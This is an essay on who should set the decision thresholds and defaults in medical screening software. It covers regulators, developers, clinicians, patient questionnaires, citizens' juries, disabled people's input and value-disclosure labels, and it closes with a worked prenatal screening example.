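Munday and Savulescu compare three ways to regulate embryo testing. In 2021, Britain allowed it only for conditions on an official list of serious disorders, and no polygenic test was on the list. The United States left the decision to companies and customers. Munday and Savulescu propose a third approach, which would permit selection according to how much a trait is likely to affect well-being. This has the advantage of making the value judgement openly, but a regulator would have to state, trait by trait, which differences between people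 make their lives worse.

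## Who should set thresholds and defaults

When screening software reports a patient's scan as "normal", that result usually depends on decisions by several people besides her doctor. The developer chose the score at which the software reports a problem. A regulator accepted the evidence of how well the software works at that score, and a hospital bought it and decided what would follow each result. In a national screening programme, a committee also advised on whom to screen and where to set the cut-off. Her doctor decides last, and only on what the others have left open.

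Who sets the threshold varies. The maker of the eye-screening system IDx-DR fixed both the threshold and the next step. The Swedish breast screening researchers picked a threshold on the manufacturer's scale, and the NHS sets the cut-off for prenatal screening in England at 1 in 150.

### What makers must disclose, and who may change a threshold

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges a device on how it performs at the threshold its maker proposes. After that, the maker generally needs the FDA's agreement to any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and moving a diagnostic program's threshold could easily do so. The exception is a change covered by a "predetermined change control plan", which describes future changes to the device. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again each time (Brown and Szewczyk,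 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives non-binding recommendations on what a plan for AI software should contain. Plans also come with performance requirements and rules on labelling or notification, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A maker could therefore move a threshold within agreed limits, and a hospital that skipped the update notes might not realise the software now flagged different patients. Broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft when the FDA put it on the lower-priority list of documents to finalise.

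The European Union's main rule on disclosure is in the AI Act. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, requires the instructions for any "high-risk" system to state its intended purpose and its level of accuracy, including the metrics. A maker could meet this requirement by publishing sensitivity and specificity at its chosen threshold, without explaining why it chose that threshold. Annex IV requires the maker to record what the system is designed to optimise, but in a technical file for the authorities that patients don't see.

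According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, hospitals must follow the maker's instructions when they use a high-risk system. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies such a system takes on the maker's legal duties. A hospital that changed a built-in threshold could take on those duties, which gives it a strong reason to leave the threshold alone even when it suits local patients badly.

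Makers of medical AI do not have to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments now in force, has postponed many of the Act's deadlines, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cooley gives the new date for AI in medical devices as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Taylor Wessing reads the May 2026 political agreement as confirming that AI-enabled devices and laboratory tests fall under the high-risk rules.

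That could still change. The European Commission's health department has separately proposed taking medical devices out of the high-risk rules unless the Commission later puts them back, according to DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape*. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's public health committee approved a version of the device law reform that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could put patients at risk. Its members earn money from such checks, but an exemption could remove the duty to publish accuracy figures under Article 13, leaving only what device law requires.

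In Great Britain, medical software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 rather than the AI Act. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency enforces these regulations, and makers have to state what a device is for and how it performs. The more important control on screening comes from outside device law, through the UK National Screening Committee. The committee advises ministers on each programme, and its criteria for a good test include an agreed cut-off. A company that supplies software to the prenatal programme cannot change the programme's 1 in 150 cut-off by updating its product.

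None of these rules requires a maker to publish how many false alarms it thought a missed case was worth.

### Developers and clinicians

The best reason to leave the threshold to developers is that they know the software. They have the validation data and can see how the rates of false positives and false negatives change with the cut-off. Hospitals that share a setting can also compare their results. Some computer scientists want developers to build social values into the software as well. Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, quoted in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Gundersen and Bærøe, 2022), want to define values such as fairness precisely and then "fix" algorithms "from the inside".

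People still have to choose the definitions, however, and a developer has no special insight into how bad a miscarriage or a missed cancer is. A developer may also fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer more than complaints about needless biopsies, which somebody else performs and pays for, so it has a reason to set its threshold low. Revised EU liability rules, due to cover products sold after 9 December 2026, let people claim for harm from defective software without proving that the maker was careless. The rules could strengthen that incentive, although one missed cancer would not show that a threshold was defective, because every threshold misses some cases.

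Gundersen and Bærøe call the traditional alternative the "ordinary evidence model", in which the doctor treats the software's output like any other test result and applies her own judgement. She knows the patient and is responsible for the decision, but she can't properly take responsibility for something she doesn't understand. If the software misses a cancer, the blame might belong to her, to the hospital that bought it or to its designers. The model also depends on an output that a doctor can weigh, and the word "negative" gives her very little information to weigh.

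For most medical AI, Gundersen and Bærøe prefer that doctors and designers collaborate from the start. Doctors could tell designers, for example, how accurate a tool needs to be for a particular task and where speed matters more than accuracy. This would probably produce better thresholds, but doctors and designers would still be deciding for patients how bad each error is.

### Fitting the threshold to the patient

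In 2022 the philosophers Jonathan Birch, Kathleen Creel and Anya Plutynski and the imaging scientist Abhinav Jha argued in *Nature Medicine* that no single threshold can suit every patient. Many diagnostic programs calculate a probability, and the four compared three things a program can do with it. It can hide the probability and apply a built-in threshold, so the clinician sees only "recall recommended". It can show the clinician the probability. Or it can combine the probability with the patient's attitude to risk and produce a recommendation for her.

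Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) suggests adjusting the software's threshold to each patient's attitude to risk. Its main example is breast screening, where some women most fear a missed cancer and others an unnecessary operation. A clinic would give each woman a questionnaire before the scan, much as financial advisers test an investor's appetite for risk. It might ask whether she would rather risk complications from surgery on a benign tumour or risk missing a cancerous one. The software could then use a threshold of 90% for someone who wants to avoid treatment and a lower one for someone who most fears a missed cancer.

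The 90% figure can only be an illustration. Under Pauker and Kassirer's rule, it would suit a woman who thought a needless investigation was nine times as bad as losing the benefit of finding a real cancer. Even among women with the highest score in the Swedish trial, radiologists found cancer in only about 1 in 14. Realistic personal thresholds would be far lower and closer together.

Birch and his colleagues would accept either a visible probability or a personal recommendation, if a clinician has the final say. Stanford HAI reports that they prefer to show the doctor the probability, because a program that sets a personal threshold by itself leaves out the doctor's judgement. The US patient-advocacy groups they surveyed mostly agreed. Most respondents accepted AI only alongside a human reader, and most worried that a doctor or program might hide uncertainty from them. However, advocates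 may want more say than other patients, and the survey dates from 2021, when far fewer people had used AI.

Rosalind McDougall, a bioethicist in Melbourne, had already made a related argument in *Computer knows best?* (2019). Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. She argues that if the value judgements in such a system are "fixed and covert", medicine risks a return to paternalism, with the computer's recommendations replacing the doctor's judgement of what is best for the patient. Suppose one treatment offers a few more months of life and another has much milder side effects. A program that ranks treatments by survival will always rank the first higher, and a patient who would have preferred the second may never learn that she had a choice. McDougall wants "value-flexible" systems that respond to each patient's goals and help doctors discuss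 them.

Fixed values and hidden values are separate problems. England's cut-off of 1 in 150 is fixed but public. A language model that follows an insurer's private instructions is very flexible, but its users can't see whose values it reflects. Secrecy seems worse than rigidity, because patients can challenge a fixed rule if they know about it.

Doctors were free to ignore Watson's advice, but optional advice can still change treatment, as it did in the experiment on respiratory failure.

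*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that asking patients only for their preferences gives them too small a role. The article draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant to propose that patients act as "fellow workers" who help interpret what a program reports. For instance, a woman who knows that she is Duffy-null may be able to explain why software has flagged her neutrophil count, an explanation that no questionnaire about risk would bring out.

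#### Objections to personal thresholds

The most serious practical difficulty is that one patient's threshold affects other patients. Suppose a clinic can perform 100 biopsies a week, and a single threshold for all patients fills every slot. If many patients choose a lower threshold and few choose a higher one, referrals might rise to 130 a week, and the queue would grow by 30 people each week. Somebody would have to decide who waits. A patient answering a questionnaire about her own fears has no reason to consider how her choice delays other people's biopsies.

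Two people with the same score would also receive different care. Supporters can reply that the two people want different things, and that nobody calls it unfair when one patient accepts an operation and another refuses. This reply works if patients' answers reflect what they want. But a woman may say she wants to avoid treatment because she has no sick pay, or because a hospital once treated her mother badly. Software that relied on her answer alone might flag her cancer later than her neighbour's, and the delay would appear in her records as her preference.

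Answers can also depend on the wording of the questions. A questionnaire about prenatal tests could move a woman's threshold by describing Down's syndrome as mild or as severe. Birch and his colleagues recognise this problem and would let patients override their usual profile on a given occasion. They also accept that many patients don't understand overdiagnosis, and that some will have no preference at all. The clinic still needs a default threshold for those patients, and somebody else has to set it.

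Showing doctors a probability helps only if they can use it. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues gave 160 gynaecologists the accuracy of mammography and the prevalence of breast cancer, then asked how likely a woman with a positive result was to have the disease. Only 21% chose the best answer, about 1 in 10. After a training session on counting women instead of combining percentages, 87% chose it. The problem is therefore fairly easy to fix, and software could help by displaying "1 woman in 10 with this result has cancer".

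The probability must also be accurate, but training methods like Tri-Reader's inflate it. When the training data are sparse or unrepresentative, Birch and his colleagues suggest showing a range of probabilities.

### Screening committees and citizens' juries

A public committee can consider everyone who depends on the same scanners and budget. The UK National Screening Committee's criteria require a programme's benefits to outweigh its harms, which include false positives, false reassurance and overtreatment. The programme must also offer reasonable value compared with other care.

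An independent panel chaired by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot weighed the benefit and harm of British breast screening in 2012. It estimated that inviting 10,000 women for screening for twenty years from the age of 50 would prevent 43 deaths from breast cancer and lead doctors to diagnose 129 cancers that would never have troubled the women. The panel concluded that screening should continue and that women should receive clear information about both the benefit and the harm.

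The panel estimated that three women are overdiagnosed for each death prevented. Its medical expertise was essential for making that estimate, but much less useful for deciding whether three was acceptable, or whether ten would have been. Experts have no special authority on that question, which is the main objection to leaving it to them.

One response is the citizens' jury, in which a dozen or so members of the public hear evidence, question experts and reach a verdict. Charlotte Paul and colleagues reported in 2008 on a jury of eleven New Zealand women in their forties, who considered whether the government should offer mammograms to all women of that age. Ten voted against, citing the test's inaccuracy in younger women and the harm it could do. The PSA blood test for prostate cancer also produces many false positives. In an Australian trial that Rae Thomas and colleagues published in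 2014, men who took part in a jury on the PSA test were less inclined to have it afterwards than men who had not.

Surveys can give nearly the opposite impression. Lisa Schwartz and colleagues found in 2000 that 63% of the American women they surveyed considered 500 or more false positives acceptable for each life that mammography saved. The jurors and the survey respondents answered different questions, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, people seem to become less tolerant of false alarms after spending a day or two thinking about what happens to those who get one.

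One jury voted on whether to offer a test and the other considered whether men should have one, so neither chose a cut-off. A jury could choose one if its organisers showed it how many cases each setting would detect and how many false alarms it would cause, as in the Tri-Reader table. The verdict would depend partly on which experts the organisers invited, and eleven people cannot represent a country. Juries are also slow. Gundersen and Bærøe would reserve wide public deliberation for technology that transforms the conditions under which doctors and patients decide together. Software that reports normal mammograms without a radiologist probably qualifies, but a routine update to a risk formula does not.

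### What say should disabled people have?

Patients usually have a say in a test because the result is about them. In prenatal screening, the person tested is the pregnant woman, but the leaflets and the list of conditions describe people who already have those conditions and whose treatment doesn't depend on the result. If only patients had a say, people with Down's syndrome would have none in a programme that exists largely to detect it.

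The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, requires governments to consult disabled people closely, through their representative organisations, on decisions that concern them. A government could argue that a laboratory cut-off concerns only pregnant women, but it would be much harder to argue this about the list of conditions to screen for, because the list identifies disabled people by their conditions.

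How much say people with a screened condition should have depends on the decision. Their claim is strongest over how the condition is described, since someone with Down's syndrome knows things about living with it that a geneticist doesn't, and women rely on that description when they choose. People with these conditions should also be heard on which conditions the programme looks for. Their claim over the cut-off is usually weaker, because moving it mainly changes how many women face further tests and false alarms, though they could fairly object to a cut-off based on the money saved by preventing births.

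British interviewees with genetic conditions disagreed about screening, so a committee with one disabled member might hear only one side. It would do better to invite several disabled people with different views and publish their disagreements. Some people with Down's syndrome would need accessible papers and more time to take part. If a committee invites their parents instead because that is easier, it will again be hearing about them from somebody else.

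A veto would go too far, because pregnant women would bear the consequences.

### Labels that show a system's values

Disclosure would leave the decision where it is and make the values behind it visible. In *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Goldberg and colleagues propose "Values In the Model" labels for medical software. The project was led by Isaac Kohane, whose team gave GPT-4 the growth hormone case, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*

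Goldberg and colleagues imagine a 60-year-old man with lower back pain. Software shaped by a hospital that charges for each procedure recommends an MRI scan, while software tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and physiotherapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so the man cannot tell from the advice that money influenced it.

For part of the label, the developer would declare whether the system had been built or instructed to take a particular side. The rest would come from testing the system on cases in which values conflict. In one such case, clinicians split 47% to 53% on whether to tube-feed a young woman with anorexia against her will when she refuses food supplements. Patients, clinicians, insurers and others would answer the same cases as the system, so the label could show, for example, that it usually sides with most insurers and seldom with most patients. Testers would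 have to replace the cases from time to time, because published ones tend to end up in the data that developers use to train new models.

Basu points out that nobody had the data to fill in the labels when the group proposed them. Basu's pilot is a weak basis for a label because it used the models' ratings of themselves. Chandak and colleagues' method, which relies on the models' decisions, is more promising.

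A program with a fixed threshold would be much easier to label. One line could state the ratio behind the threshold, for example that a missed cancer counts as no worse than about 14 false positives. Hospitals could use that ratio directly to compare products.

A label cannot show which values are right. Parents of a short boy might learn from it that a model favours insurers' interests, but not whether growth hormone is worth the injections. A label also doesn't help a patient much if her hospital has only one system. With language models, a hospital's private instructions can also change the advice, so a label based on the developer's version could be wrong about the version the hospital uses. Testers would have to examine the system as the hospital has set it up.

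### One risk score, three women

Suppose software correctly estimates that three pregnant women each have a 1 in 200 chance of carrying a baby with Down's syndrome. The service offers women it flags amniocentesis, which has a 1 in 200 risk of miscarriage. Ana thinks an affected birth would be twice as bad as a miscarriage, Beth thinks the reverse, and Chloe doesn't know how the two compare. By the formula for amniocentesis, Ana's threshold is 1 in 400 and Beth's is 1 in 100.

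| Who decides | Cut-off | Ana | Beth | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer using the old American figure | 1 in 270 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
| National committee using the English figure | 1 in 150 | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| Software using a questionnaire | Her own | Flagged | Not flagged | Depends on the default |
| Doctor who sees the probability | None | Probably flagged | Probably not flagged | Depends on the conversation |

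The developer's cut-off suits Ana and the committee's suits Beth, but failing to offer Ana the test is worse than making Beth an offer she doesn't want. Beth can refuse, though the offer will cause her some worry. Ana may never learn that she could have asked for the test. When a flag leads only to an offer, this is a reason to set the cut-off below the women's average threshold, as far as staff and money allow.

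Chloe's result still depends on a number someone else chose. If she leaves the questionnaire blank, the software will flag her if the default is 1 in 270 but not if it is 1 in 150. A citizens' jury could choose the default but could not work out what Chloe wants. Talking to a doctor may help her decide, though much will depend on how the doctor describes Down's syndrome. People with the condition could improve that description without having any control over her choice.

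All three women would learn from a label that, at this risk of miscarriage, the developer's cut-off implies an affected birth is 1.35 times as bad as a miscarriage, and the committee's implies it is 0.75 times as bad. The label would not change who is flagged, but Ana could use it to argue for a test.

If the hospital can perform only one amniocentesis, it can't use the women's scores to choose between them, but it can use their preferences. Beth doesn't want the test and Chloe is unsure, so Ana should have it. Personal thresholds can lengthen a queue when many patients are anxious, but here asking the women what they want avoids giving the place to someone who doesn't want it.

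A committee could keep one public cut-off for automatic offers and still serve Ana better. It would have to make sure that every woman below the cut-off saw her own figure and knew she could ask for a test. Some of those women would ask, so the service would need to budget for more tests than the automatic offers would require.
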